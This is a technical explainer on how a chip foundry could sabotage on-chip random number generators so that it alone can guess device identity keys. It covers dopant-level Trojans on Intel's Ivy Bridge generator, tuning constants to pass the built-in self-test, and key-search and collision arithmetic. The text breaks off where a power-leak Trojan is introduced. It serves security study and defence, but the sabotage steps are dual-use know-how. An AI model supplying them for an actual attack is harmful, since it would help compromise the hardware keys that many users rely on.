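# Sabotage of on-chip random number generators by a chip foundry, and the keys it would weaken

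## How a chip makes its own identity key, and what a foundry can change

A chip can hold an identity key, a private key that no other chip has, and use it to prove which chip it is. Phones, servers and AI accelerators use such keys, and some chips generate their own from random bits that a circuit on the chip produces. Chip designers often send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry builds the random number generator along with the rest of the chip, and could deliberately build it wrong. If the altered generator had only a modest number of possible outputs, and the foundry knew which ones, the foundry could work out the private key of any affected chip and pass off other hardware as that chip.

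A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry that serves an attacker. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had yet reported one in practice, so what researchers knew about such attacks came from Trojans they had designed themselves.

### From noise to random bits

Keys must be unpredictable, but digital circuits are designed to be predictable, so a random number generator starts from an entropy source, a circuit whose physical noise supplies the unpredictability. *Getting Randomness Right* (McKay, 2026), a guide to the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives ring oscillators, metastable latches and thermal noise as examples. A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters that switches between 0 and 1 with slightly irregular timing. A metastable latch is a storage circuit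 that stays between 0 and 1 until noise pushes it to one or the other.

Raw noise is rarely even. Ones may come up more often than zeros, or each bit may lean towards repeating the last one. Engineers express what unpredictability remains as min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the likeliest outcome:

H = −log₂(p_max)

A fair coin flip has one bit of min-entropy, while a bit that comes up 1 three quarters of the time has about 0.415. An uneven source is still usable if the rest of the generator allows for it. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), the NIST standard on assembling generators, mentions a source whose 8-bit outputs each carry at least five bits of entropy. According to McKay's guide, the raw output of a sound entropy source may fail statistical tests for randomness.

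OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, is a convenient example of the remaining stages because its engineers publish the numbers. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the noise source is expected to deliver roughly 50,000 bits a second, in symbols of four bits. Health tests run on these raw symbols:

- The repetition count test looks for a bit stuck at one value.
- The adaptive proportion test checks that the share of ones stays near half.
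- The bucket test counts how often each four-bit symbol turns up.
- The Markov test counts how often the bits switch. It would reject a stream such as 01010101, which has equal numbers of ones and zeros and almost no entropy.

By default, two failing test windows in a row stop the block and raise an alert.

Symbols that pass go into a conditioner, a fixed function that compresses long, uneven input into a shorter string. OpenTitan's conditioner uses the hash function SHA-3. In normal operation, it turns 512 symbols (2,048 bits) into a 384-bit seed, which takes about 41 milliseconds at the expected noise rate.

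For the seed to be fully unpredictable, each raw bit must contribute at least 384/2,048 (about 0.19) bits of min-entropy. McKay stresses that conditioning can concentrate entropy but cannot add any. If a defect got past the health tests and left a tenth of the required min-entropy, the conditioner would still emit 384 bits that looked as random as before, but they would carry only about 38 bits of min-entropy.

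The seed then starts a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG), an algorithm that expands it into as many random-looking bits as the chip needs. The same seed always gives the same output, so the seed and the algorithm's internal state have to stay secret. Barker and colleagues define the security goal as a guessing problem. An adversary receives a string that came either from the generator or from an ideal source of randomness, and may perform 2^w computations to decide which. Against a generator with a security strength of s bits, where s is at least w, the adversary's chance of being right should be no better than

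1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε

where ε is at most 2^−32. With s = 128 and w = 64, the adversary might as well toss a coin. When w reaches s, the first two terms add up to 1 and the guarantee is gone. The strength s depends on the seed being as unpredictable as the designer believes. A DRBG that runs from a seed known to the foundry produces output that looks ideal to everybody else, and the foundry can compute every bit of it.

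Many generators reseed from time to time. Once enough fresh entropy has gone in, an attacker who had learned the old state can no longer predict the output. Reseeding cannot repair an identity key that came from a bad seed, because the chip draws that key once and keeps it. The NIST standard also allows a generator with no entropy source of its own. Another generator seeds it once in its lifetime over a physically secure channel, so the chip depends on whoever supplied that seed.

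### From random bits to an identity

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a self-generation procedure in which the chip uses its entropy source during manufacturing to create a set of device secrets. The chip stores them in flash and one-time-programmable memory, and locks the latter. It calculates its identity key from these secrets in a fixed series of steps. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the last steps are to combine a root key with constants to get a seed, and to turn the seed into the private key of a public-key pair.

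The chip sends out only the public half of its key pair, with an integrity tag showing that the key came from the device and that nobody changed it on the way. A provisioning appliance, which is a server on the factory floor with a hardware security module for its own signing keys, checks the tag and signs a certificate. The certificate states that the public key belongs to a genuine chip from this maker. Neither the tag nor the certificate is evidence of how the chip generated its secrets, so a chip with a sabotaged generator would still get a certificate.

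All the randomness enters at the start of this chain, so anyone who knows the constants and can reproduce the device secrets can compute the same private key. An attacker can check a guessed secret without access to the chip, by deriving the corresponding public key and comparing it with the one in the certificate.

The key is mainly used for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In one of its examples, a bank's back-end system refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

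The identity key can endorse other keys instead of signing every statement directly. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, it endorses a key for the chip's owner, and the owner's key endorses the keys that individual applications use. Anyone with a copy of the identity key can therefore certify any keys they choose, and a verifier who relies only on signatures cannot tell those made with the copy from the chip's own.

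### Why the chip makes the key itself

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2026) distinguishes device-generated keys from infrastructure-generated or injected keys, which a factory system creates and loads into the chip. Another option is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a chip-specific value from small manufacturing variations.

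Having a chip generate its own private key helps keep the key secret, because the key never has to leave the chip and no factory server holds a list of keys that somebody could steal or demand. OpenTitan does not trust the foundry, or the contractor that packages and tests the chips, to keep device secrets. It supports both self-generation and injection. With injection, the provisioning appliance generates the secrets, encrypts them for one particular chip and sends them over, so for a time the secrets exist outside the chip and their security depends on the appliance.

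When a chip generates its own key, the factory has no secret to copy, but nobody else contributes any randomness. If the foundry has weakened the generator, the chip produces a guessable key that the foundry can reconstruct later. OpenTitan's published requirements cover keeping keys secret and authenticating devices in the factory. They include the assumption that the foundry does not collude with the packaging contractor to attack that authentication. A foundry that alters the generator does not need to collude, because the device it delivers is authentic in every respect that the procedure checks.

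### From layout to silicon

Designers write a digital circuit as text in a hardware description language. Software translates the text into a network of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks such as an inverter or a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit), then places the cells and wires them together. The result is the layout, a GDSII file that gives the exact shape of every transistor part and every wire. Advanced factories cost so much that most design houses no longer own one, so they send this file to another company (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*).

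The foundry turns the layout into masks. Each mask is a template that sets where one layer or dopant goes on every chip made with it. Dopants are impurities that control how silicon conducts. Some make a region n-type, where electrons carry the current, while others make it p-type, where the current is carried by gaps left by missing electrons, which behave like positive charges.

An inverter shows what the two types do. It turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, with two transistors that share an input and an output:

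- The p-type transistor links the output to the supply voltage. It has p-type contact regions in a bed of n-type silicon, the n-well, and conducts when the input is low.
- The n-type transistor links the output to ground. It has n-type contact regions in p-type silicon, and conducts when the input is high.

A low input connects the output to the supply, so the output goes high. A high input connects the output to ground, so it goes low.

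Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the dopants in an inverter can make it output a 1 whatever its input. If the contact regions of the p-type transistor receive n-type dopant, they become the same type as the n-well around them. The well is normally connected to the supply, so the output is now permanently connected to it too. A corresponding change in the other transistor cuts the path to ground. The inverter's wires, gates and active-region outlines remain exactly as designed. Doping a smaller area than intended leaves the transistor working but makes it weaker.

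A foundry could probably do this, since some commercial chips already use very similar dopant changes to hide their circuits from competitors who open and photograph them.

A mask applies to every chip made with it, so the attacker does not have to pick out particular chips, and a defender who opens any one of them will have the alteration under the microscope. But many detection methods compare a suspect chip with a golden chip, one known to be free of tampering. When the change is in the mask, the whole production run has it, so comparing chips from that run with one another will not reveal it. According to Becker and colleagues, the usual way to establish that a chip is golden is to open it, photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the photographs with the layout. This destroys the chip, and they judge that it does not usually reveal dopant changes, especially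 in chips with small feature sizes.

### The attacker

Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design itself is free of sabotage, which excludes disloyal employees of the design house, tampered design software and malicious circuit blocks bought from other firms. The sabotage they consider therefore happens between the finished layout and the finished chip. The foundry as a company might make the change, on its own initiative or under pressure from a government. A single engineer there could also make it, as could an outsider who intercepts the files in transit or breaks into the foundry's storage.

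An interceptor can change only what the files contain, but the foundry controls the masks and every process step, including how much dopant goes in.

The foundry has the chip's geometry but normally lacks the circuit description, with its names and structure. In principle it can reconstruct the circuit from the geometry, which includes every cell and wire. It then has to find the random number generator among perhaps millions of cells and understand it well enough to weaken it without breaking it.

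Adding new circuitry is also harder for a foundry than for a designer. Many published Trojans consist of extra logic written into the hardware description. Becker and colleagues doubted that a foundry could realistically add such logic, because it would have to find free space and route new connections through a finished layout, and the extra gates would be easy to see under a microscope. A foundry can more easily change what is already there, by altering the dopants of existing transistors or replacing one standard cell with another from the same library.

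Dorschel and colleagues study only cell replacement. They note that one person with access to the files could do it without the rest of the factory noticing. They exclude dopant and process changes, partly because such changes often need more collusion or a visible departure from normal practice, and partly because they see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited powers. This restriction makes sense for a study of microscope images, but it is too narrow for random number generators, where the best-known attack is a dopant change. The attacker considered here can therefore also alter dopants and process steps.

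Such an attacker could have several distinct aims. One is to have the Trojan leak a sound key through a hidden channel, such as the chip's power consumption. The attacker must then be able to pick up the signal. Becker and colleagues also built a Trojan of this kind, in a cipher circuit that was supposed to resist power measurements.

Another aim of sabotage is to disable the chip. Shiyanovskii and colleagues changed dopant concentrations so that circuits would age faster. A reported drawback is that it is hard to predict when such a chip will fail.

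Guessing a key differs from both because the chip keeps working and sends out nothing it should not. The attacker needs only the public key, knowledge of how the generator was altered, and enough computing power to try the keys that remain possible. The guessing can be done years later and from anywhere.

### Why the generator is an attractive target

Factories test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the answers the design predicts, so an adder that receives 2 and 3 must return 5. But a random number generator asked for 128 bits may return any of 2^128 strings, all equally correct and equally likely, including a string of 128 zeros.

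A sabotaged generator picks from too few possible outputs, and a single output doesn't show how many there were. Each chip generates only one private identity key and keeps it secret, so a tester sees only the public key. The public key looks equally arbitrary whether the private key was one of 2^256 possibilities or one of 2^30.

This holds for the generator as a whole but not for all its parts. The conditioner and the DRBG are deterministic, so a known input must give a known output, and NIST's standards call for health tests on the DRBG's functions. Many chips also carry a built-in self-test (BIST), a circuit that checks other circuits, usually at power-up. Becker and colleagues give two reasons such tests are of limited use against a Trojan. A BIST usually covers only some of the possible errors, so an attacker can choose a change that it misses. The foundry also manufactures the BIST,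 since it is on the same chip.

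## How much randomness must be lost before keys can be guessed

A sound chip draws its identity key from so many possibilities that nobody can try them all. To guess the key, a foundry would have to reduce that number drastically. OpenTitan's generator starts from a 384-bit seed. Suppose the chip turns the seed into a key pair on a 255-bit elliptic curve, a common type with private keys of about that length. Even without sabotage, an attacker can in principle compute the private key from the public key in about 2^127 steps, according to *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free* (Bernstein, 2015). If the seed lost 250 of its 384 bits of entropy, guessing it would still take longer than that computation.

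Min-entropy measures the randomness that remains. It equals −log₂(p_max), where p_max is the probability of the most likely outcome, so 2^n equally likely outcomes have n bits. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) defines entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the outcome, so it can differ from one person to another. A private key may have 256 bits of min-entropy for the chip's buyer but 32 bits for the foundry that altered the generator.

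The same standard gives a small example of a long output with few possible values. A function hashes an input of any length, keeps only 64 bits of the result, then hashes two copies of those 64 bits and returns 128 bits. The output can take at most 2^64 values because it depends only on those 64 bits. A sabotaged generator has a similar bottleneck, and the foundry knows how it works.

### Searching for one chip's key

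Suppose the alteration leaves n bits that the foundry cannot predict, with all 2^n combinations equally likely. To test one combination, the foundry fills in the bits it knows, repeats the chip's calculation on its own computers, and compares the resulting public key with the one in the chip's certificate. A full search takes 2^n trials, and on average the foundry finds the match about halfway through.

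Each extra bit doubles the time a full search takes. With n = 32 and one million trials a second, the search takes 2^32/10^6 ≈ 4,295 seconds, or about 72 minutes. With n = 64 and 10^12 trials a second, it takes about 213 days.

How hard it is to reach these speeds depends on how much computation each trial takes. If a trial takes 100,000 simple operations, which is a rough guess, a 3 GHz processor core manages about 30,000 trials a second, and a server with 33 such cores manages a million. Reaching 10^12 trials a second would take a million of those servers, or chips built for the job. That rate comes to about 2^81 operations a year. Bernstein estimated in 2015 that serious attackers could already perform more than 2^80 useful operations a year. By his figure for the graphics processors of the time, 2^81 operations a year would draw roughly 11 megawatts, about a sixth of the capacity he gives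 for the power substation at one US National Security Agency computer centre. Hardware has improved since then. A 64-bit search is therefore realistic for a government, and anyone who knows the alteration and owns a decent server can do a 32-bit search.

Real defects may well leave some combinations more likely than others. Sönmez Turan and colleagues consider an adversary who wants to recover as many secrets as possible with the fewest guesses. The adversary tries the most likely values first and moves on to another secret after k failures. With the best choice of k, the expected number of guesses per success is between 1/(2p_max) + 1/2 and 1/p_max, so min-entropy overstates this adversary's work by at most one bit.

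That result is about an attacker who doesn't care which chip they break. A generator that produces one fixed key one time in 1,024 and otherwise works perfectly has a min-entropy of only 10 bits. An attacker who tries the fixed key on every chip will break about one in 1,024, but the remaining chips are as safe as before.

### Searching for many keys at once

A changed mask weakens every chip made with it, so the foundry can search for all their keys together. It sorts the N public keys into a list and looks up each candidate in the whole list. Each trial now has N chances of a match, and the first hit comes after about

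2^n/N

trials. For a million chips with n = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10^13 trials. At 10^12 trials a second the first key falls in about 18 seconds, and even at a million a second it falls in about 213 days. A foundry that carries on through all 2^n combinations recovers all million keys, for little more than the price of searching for one.

Bernstein describes the same reduction in guesses for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. An attacker who has 2^40 ciphertexts, each made by encrypting the same known block under a different 128-bit key, can expect to find one of the keys within 2^88 guesses. Finding one particular key would take about 2^127 guesses.

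Sound elliptic-curve keys offer no such saving. Finding any one of 2^40 private keys takes about as long as finding a single given key, because the best attack can already make as many targets as it needs from one key. Using only the public key, the attacker adds known random numbers to the unknown private key, and each sum becomes a new, related target.

Sabotage removes this protection. The foundry can guess from a list that all the chips share instead of attacking the curve, and every additional chip on the market makes each guess more likely to succeed.

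### Repeated keys

The shared list can also give the foundry away. If two chips draw the same n bits, they end up with the same private key and the same public key, and anybody who compares their certificates can see it. A fleet of N chips contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n. The expected number of identical pairs is therefore about

N²/2^(n+1)

A million chips give about 116 identical pairs at n = 32 and almost none at n = 64:

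| Unpredictable bits (n) | Full search at 10^6 trials a second | Full search at 10^12 trials a second | Expected identical pairs among a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72 minutes | 0.004 seconds | 116 |
| 40 | 13 days | 1.1 seconds | 0.45 |
| 48 | 8.9 years | 4.7 minutes | 0.002 |
| 64 | 585,000 years | 213 days | 0.00000003 |
| 80 | 38 billion years | 38,000 years | practically 0 |

Keys from a sound generator would essentially never repeat, so one confirmed repeat shows that something is wrong with the generator, though the fault could be accidental. A computer can sort a million public keys in seconds to find repeats, but the search has to be done by somebody who has all the keys, such as the chip maker. A customer with 10,000 chips would expect only about 0.01 identical pairs, even at n = 32.

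The saboteur wants n to be small enough that guessing is fast, but large enough that keys do not repeat. For a million chips, the expected number of pairs with matching keys drops below one at n = 39. A government that can run 10^12 trials a second can choose any n from the mid-40s to the mid-60s with little compromise. An attacker with a single server has less choice. At n = 48, guessing the key of one particular chip would take that attacker up to 8.9 years, although the first hit among a million chips would still come in about five minutes.

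Making some keys likelier than others does not help the saboteur avoid identical keys. If G guesses are enough to break a fraction P of N chips, the expected number of identical pairs is at least N²P²/(2G), and it is lowest when the guessed keys are equally likely. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, proves a related result for a single guess. If a saboteur can guess a generator's output with probability p, two runs from fresh seeds must produce the same output with probability at least p². An outsider can check for such matches without knowing anything about the sabotage.

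If the generator mixes in the chip's serial number, two chips that draw the same n bits still compute different keys, so the fleet shows no identical pairs even at n = 32. The keys remain just as guessable for the foundry, because a serial number is not normally secret. The foundry puts the target's serial number into the calculation and tries the same 2^n combinations. A foundry that can only alter existing transistors might struggle to add this mixing, but some honest designs already feed a chip-specific value into the DRBG.

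Each trial now applies to only one serial number, so the saboteur can no longer test one guess against many chips at once. At n = 64, a million chips would take a million searches of up to 213 days each.

The serial number also stays the same when a chip restarts. If a tester can restart one chip repeatedly and have it generate a fresh key each time, the formula for identical pairs applies, with N as the number of restarts. The tester should expect one repeat after about 93,000 restarts at n = 32, or about 6 billion at n = 64. The NIST validation procedure that Sönmez Turan and colleagues set out requires only 1,000 restarts. It also samples the noise source directly, so it would not detect a bottleneck after the source.

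### Why outputs alone cannot settle the matter

Buller, Kaufer and colleagues (2023) write in *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* that neither analysis of a generator nor a sample of its data can generally establish that its output has almost one bit of entropy per bit. They instead define full entropy through a guessing game like the one Barker and colleagues use for DRBGs, but with an adversary who has unlimited computing power. The outputs have full entropy if this adversary's probability of telling them from ideal outputs is at most 1/2 + δ, for some small δ.

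In this game, the unlimited adversary could recognize a sabotaged generator with near certainty from a single output. Suppose the generator has a secret 128-bit constant and n = 64. Across all possible constants, generators of this design can produce at most 2^192 different 256-bit strings. A truly random 256-bit string would have only about a 1 in 2^64 chance of being one of them.

Real testers do not have unlimited computing power. They would have to find the constant, and with 2^128 possibilities that is hopeless if the generator uses it well. What the saboteur needs is a pseudorandom function, which is a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing time. Let F be such a function, with the foundry's constant as its key, and let the generator apply F to n fresh random bits each time. A tester who sees q outputs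 can then beat a coin toss by at most about

δ + q²/2^(n+1)

Here δ is the most that anyone could gain by attacking F itself in the same computing time. The other term bounds the chance that two outputs match, using the same calculation as for identical key pairs. For n = 64 and a million outputs, this term is about 3 in 100 million. The bound applies to every efficient test of the outputs, including the standard test suites.

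It rests on several assumptions:

- F really is pseudorandom. Many DRBGs use AES for this job, and nobody has proved that AES qualifies. The AI company Anthropic has published an improved attack on AES, found by its model Claude Mythos, but according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* it applies to a reduced-round version, which scrambles the data fewer times than the real cipher.
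- The tester does not know the constant. If a crude alteration simply fills part of the generator's state with zeros, a tester who suspects this can run the foundry's own search.
- The tester sees only outputs. The bound does not apply to somebody who opens the chip, measures its power consumption or reads values from inside the generator.
- The altered circuit works as described. The mathematics shows that an undetectable design can exist, but a foundry still has to produce it by changing a finished layout.

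Dodis and colleagues study a harder problem for the saboteur, in which everyone can read the algorithm and its constants. The saboteur creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key as part of the algorithm, and keeps the secret key. For the backdoored generator to count as secure, its outputs must look random to anyone who has only the public key. The secret key must still let the saboteur break the generator, for instance by working out its internal state and then predicting all its future outputs.

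One of their constructions uses a mathematical group with a fixed element g. The saboteur chooses a secret number x and publishes X = g^x. When the generator's state is s, it outputs g^s and moves to the new state X^s. The saboteur can compute this new state by raising the output to the power x, because g^(sx) = X^s. Anyone else would have to notice a relation between g^s and X^s. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography but unproven, is that nobody can do this efficiently in a suitable group. The construction also needs a group whose elements look like random strings of bits.

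Dodis and colleagues prove that backdoored generators of this kind exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random. Cryptographers believe that several existing schemes have this property. A test that efficiently caught every backdoored generator would break all of these schemes.

The equivalence may also explain why nobody has reported a backdoored generator built only from ordinary ciphers and hash functions, since nobody knows how to make public-key encryption from those alone. A foundry, however, needs only an ordinary cipher, because it hides its constant in the silicon, where a tester who looks only at outputs cannot read it.

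But anyone who reads the constant can guess the keys as easily as the foundry can. Adam Young and Moti Yung, who began the study of such attacks in 1996 under the name kleptography, looked for ways to keep others from sharing the attacker's advantage. Their *Kleptography* lists fixing the pseudorandom generator inside a device among the simple attacks. A reverse engineer who finds a fixed seed can also calculate the private keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography*. Young and Yung's alternative is a SETUP ("secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection"). The device contains only the attacker's public key, so a reverse engineer can discover the sabotage but cannot exploit it.

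Such a trapdoor is less convenient against a chip that makes a single identity key. In the construction with g and X, the saboteur can calculate the next state from one visible output but cannot recover s from g^s. If s is the private key and g^s the public key, the trapdoor lets the foundry calculate whatever the generator produces afterwards, but not the private key. To get that key, the foundry would need to see an earlier output from the same generator. If the sabotage instead limits the chip to a short list of possible keys, the foundry can find the private key from the public key alone.

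## The 2013 dopant attack on a design derived from Intel's random number generator

A foundry that wants to be the only one able to guess a chip's keys needs a generator whose output depends on a secret constant and only a few unpredictable bits. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described how a foundry could turn a finished layout into such a generator by changing only the dopants. Their main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which went on sale in 2012. They chose it because a weakness there would affect many people, and because Intel had published the generator's design and testing methods. They worked from those descriptions and did not alter an Intel chip.

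### How dopants fix an inverter's output

The simplest sabotaged circuit is an inverter that always outputs a 1. Each of its transistors has two contact regions, the source and the drain, and a strip of polysilicon between them switches the transistor on and off. In the p-type transistor, the source connects to the supply and the drain connects to the inverter's output. The boundary between the p-type drain and the n-type silicon around it, called the n-well, normally keeps current from flowing between the two.

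When Becker and colleagues swap the dopant, that boundary disappears, and the output stays at the supply voltage regardless of the voltage on the polysilicon strip. Chip designers build the same structure, called a well tap, to hold a well at the supply voltage.

The n-type transistor would still connect the output to ground whenever the input was high, causing a short circuit. To prevent this, Becker and colleagues also change the dopant under that transistor's source contact. The contact then leads into the surrounding p-type silicon instead of the transistor, so the transistor has no path to ground. They don't change the drain, because a p-type drain would tie the output to ground. Mirroring these changes gives an inverter that always outputs a 0.

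Because the metal, polysilicon and wells stay the same, Becker and colleagues described the change in 2013 as practically invisible under a microscope. In the extended 2014 version, they wrote "very close to invisible" and limited the claim to the inspection methods of the time. Other researchers soon saw such doping with an electron microscope.

### Intel's generator

Software on an Ivy Bridge processor requests random numbers with an instruction named RDRAND, which Intel (2018) describes as useful for generating high-quality keys. The security company Cryptography Research reviewed the generator for Intel. Hamburg, Kocher and Marson (2012), in *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator*, describe these stages:

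- The entropy source is a metastable latch made of two inverters that feed each other. After each bit, a feedback circuit shifts a little charge between two capacitors to keep the latch near its balance point. The source produces about three billion bits a second.
- Health tests count six short patterns in every block of 256 raw bits. A block must contain between 110 and 164 ones, for example. About 1% of perfectly random blocks fail, so the generator tolerates some failures, but it treats the source as sound only while at least half of the last 256 blocks pass.
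- The conditioner uses AES to compress raw blocks into a 256-bit seed. The AES key for this step is not secret and is the same in every chip.
- A DRBG, which Becker and colleagues call the rate matcher, produces the output.

The rate matcher keeps its state in two 128-bit registers, K and c. For each 128-bit output r it calculates

c ← c + 1

r = AES_K(c)

so K acts as an encryption key and c as a counter. It then encrypts two more counter values and uses the results to update both registers. When a new seed is ready, it mixes one half into K and the other half into c.

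The two published accounts differ slightly. In Becker and colleagues' equations, each update combines the new values with the old contents of the registers, while in Hamburg and colleagues' account the new values replace the old ones. The attack works either way, but the difference shows that Becker and colleagues were not working from Intel's actual circuit.

Hamburg and colleagues found a wide margin of safety against poor noise. During start-up, at least 129 healthy blocks, or 33,024 raw bits, go into the half of the seed that sets K. If each raw bit carried only 0.004 bits of min-entropy, the total would still be about 132 bits, enough to fill K.

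None of this protects against the dopant change, which sabotages the registers that are supposed to hold the seed. Becker and colleagues leave everything before the rate matcher unchanged, so the noise is sound, the health tests pass and the conditioner delivers a good seed.

### Leaving n unpredictable bits

Each bit of K and c is stored in its own flip-flop. The type that Becker and colleagues used has 32 transistors and two outputs, one the inverse of the other. They fix each output as they do the inverter's, by changing two transistors, so they alter four of the 32. The other 28 still switch normally, so an altered flip-flop draws only slightly less power than an unaltered one.

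They do this to all 128 flip-flops of K and to 128 − n flip-flops of c, a total of 256 − n, and choose the constant values themselves. At n = 32, they change 896 transistors in 224 flip-flops and add no transistors or wires to the chip.

An attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing an output of a sound generator. In the altered one, the foundry knows K and all but n bits of c, so only 2^n outputs are possible and the foundry's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2^n. At n = 32, it could store every possible output in about 69 gigabytes. A fresh seed does not help, because it gives new random values only to the n working bits of c and leaves the fixed flip-flops unchanged.

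The output still looks random to anyone who doesn't know the constants. Changing a single bit of the input to AES flips about half of the output bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without the key. Intel's unmodified design therefore already contains the pseudorandom function that a saboteur needs, and the foundry only has to stop its key from changing.

Becker and colleagues ran NIST's statistical test suite on output with n = 32, and the output passed every test. They do not say how much output they tested. The result is unsurprising because the suite could find patterns in this output only by detecting a weakness in AES or repeated outputs, and its tests do not search for repeated 128-bit values.

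Someone who searched for repeats would find one quickly. At n = 32, one repeat is expected in about 93,000 outputs, which take up only 1.5 megabytes. According to Hamburg and colleagues, the generator can deliver 800 megabytes a second, so collecting that much takes about two milliseconds. At n = 64, it would take two minutes and 97 gigabytes of storage. Becker and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot tell the altered design from a sound one. That is too strong for a processor that supplies random numbers on request, but closer to the truth for a chip that uses its generator only internally, to make a single identity key.

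### Satisfying the self-test

An altered generator must also pass the built-in self-test, which disconnects the entropy source and feeds a fixed sequence of bits through the rest of the generator. A working generator always produces the same four 128-bit outputs from this sequence. The test circuit compresses the actual outputs into a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum designed to catch accidental errors, and compares it with a value wired into the chip. If the two differ, RDRAND returns only zeros and signals a failure.

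The altered rate matcher's four outputs differ from the correct ones, so comparing all 512 bits would reveal the change. But the test compares only a 32-bit checksum, which has 2^32 possible values, so on average 2^480 different 512-bit strings share each one. A wrong result has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of having the right checksum. The test is therefore excellent at catching accidental defects, since each defect produces only one wrong result.

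The test input never changes, so even the n working bits of c take known values during the test. A saboteur can therefore calculate in advance what the altered generator would output for any choice of constants, and try choices until one gives the right checksum. At n = 32 there are 2^224 ways to choose the constants, and about 2^192 of them should pass.

Becker and colleagues estimated that the search would take 2^31 tries on average. Since each try succeeds or fails independently, 2^32 is the better figure, but either number of tries takes little computation. A much longer checksum would make the search impractical.

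The researchers also considered a cruder method, sabotaging the self-test so that it never reports an error. But factories expect some chips to fail, so a test that passed every chip could look suspicious. With well-chosen constants, the self-test still rejects chips with ordinary defects.

After the checksum comparison, the self-test clears the registers, reconnects the entropy source and examines the noise. The chip passes this part of the test because its entropy source is sound.

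Most digital circuits have another safeguard, a scan chain, which links the flip-flops so that factory testers can load values into them and read them back. Testers would immediately notice a flip-flop that never changes. Intel left scan chains out of the generator and relied on the self-test, because an attacker could use the same connections to read or control secret values. This protects users from attackers who obtain a finished chip, but leaves them more exposed to sabotage by the people who make it. In a comment on Schneier's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), Nicholas Weaver pointed out that this attack would have failed if testers could read the generator's full output during the test. *Improved Approaches to Online Health Testing in SP800-90 RNGs* (2015), by Intel's David Johnston, lists scan and known-answer tests alongside built-in self-tests as ways to check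 the deterministic part of a generator.

Becker and colleagues explain how to find suitable constants but do not publish any. To find constants that work on a real Ivy Bridge processor, a saboteur would need the exact test sequence, the checksum formula and the details of the circuit. In the slides for their talk, Becker and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the design and learning the test procedure are probably the limiting factors in practice. A foundry can see everything on the chip, including the expected checksum, but still has to work out what each part does.

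### What this would do to a 384-bit private key

The generator's outputs are 128 bits long, but many private keys are longer. A chip with this generator could make a 384-bit private key, a common size for elliptic curves, from three outputs in a row. The number of possible keys would then depend on whether the generator reseeds between those outputs.

If all three outputs come from the same seed, the key has only n unpredictable bits, so it is no harder to guess than a single output, even though it is three times as long. The generator updates its registers after each output, but the update is a fixed calculation from their current contents. K cannot change, and the foundry can compute each new value of c from the previous one. Once the foundry has guessed the n working bits behind the first output, it can compute the other two.

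If the generator reseeds before each output, the working bits of c get new random values every time. The foundry then has to guess n bits for each third of the key, so the key has 3n unpredictable bits.

Hamburg and colleagues give enough detail to work out when each case applies. After the self-test, the generator reseeds once and then produces four outputs to fill its buffer. A chip that made its identity key immediately after power-up, from the first 384 bits in the buffer, would draw the whole key from one seed. Under light or moderate load, the generator reseeds before every output. Under heavy load, Intel's simulations suggest that it reseeds within 22 outputs, although the design allows up to 512. If it reseeds exactly every 22, then 20 of the 22 possible starting points give three outputs from a single seed:

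| When the chip draws the three outputs | Seeds behind the key | Unpredictable bits | At n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after power-up | 1 | n | 32 |
| Under heavy load, reseeding every 22 outputs | 1 (91% of keys) or 2 (9%) | n or 2n | 32 or 64 |
| Under light or moderate load | 3 | 3n | 96 |

An identity key is probably among the first things a new chip generates, so the top row may well apply.

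The foundry may be able to find a key with 3n unpredictable bits in fewer than 2^(3n) steps. If the chip joins the three outputs end to end to form its private key, the public key is a sum of three points on the curve, one for each output. The foundry can then use a meet-in-the-middle search, a standard technique that uses extra memory to save time. It stores the possible contributions of one output in a table, then checks combinations of the other two against it. This takes about 2^(2n) steps and a table with 2^n entries. At n = 32, that is about 2^64 steps, which a government could manage.

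The shortcut fails if the chip makes the private key from a single hash of all three outputs, because the public key is then no longer a sum of separate parts. The foundry would have to try up to 2^96 combinations, which would take about 2.5 billion years at 10^12 trials a second.

The foundry cannot control how busy the generator will be, so it could choose a smaller n to be safe. A hashed key that draws on three seeds would stay within a 64-bit search only if n were at most 21. But at n = 21, anyone who can read the generator's output directly should expect a repeat among about 2,000 outputs.

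### A second Trojan that leaks a key through power consumption

Becker and colleagues also used dopants to make a circuit leak a key that was properly random. They targeted an S-box, the part of AES that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, so an attacker who measures the power consumption of an ordinary S-box many times can often work out the key.

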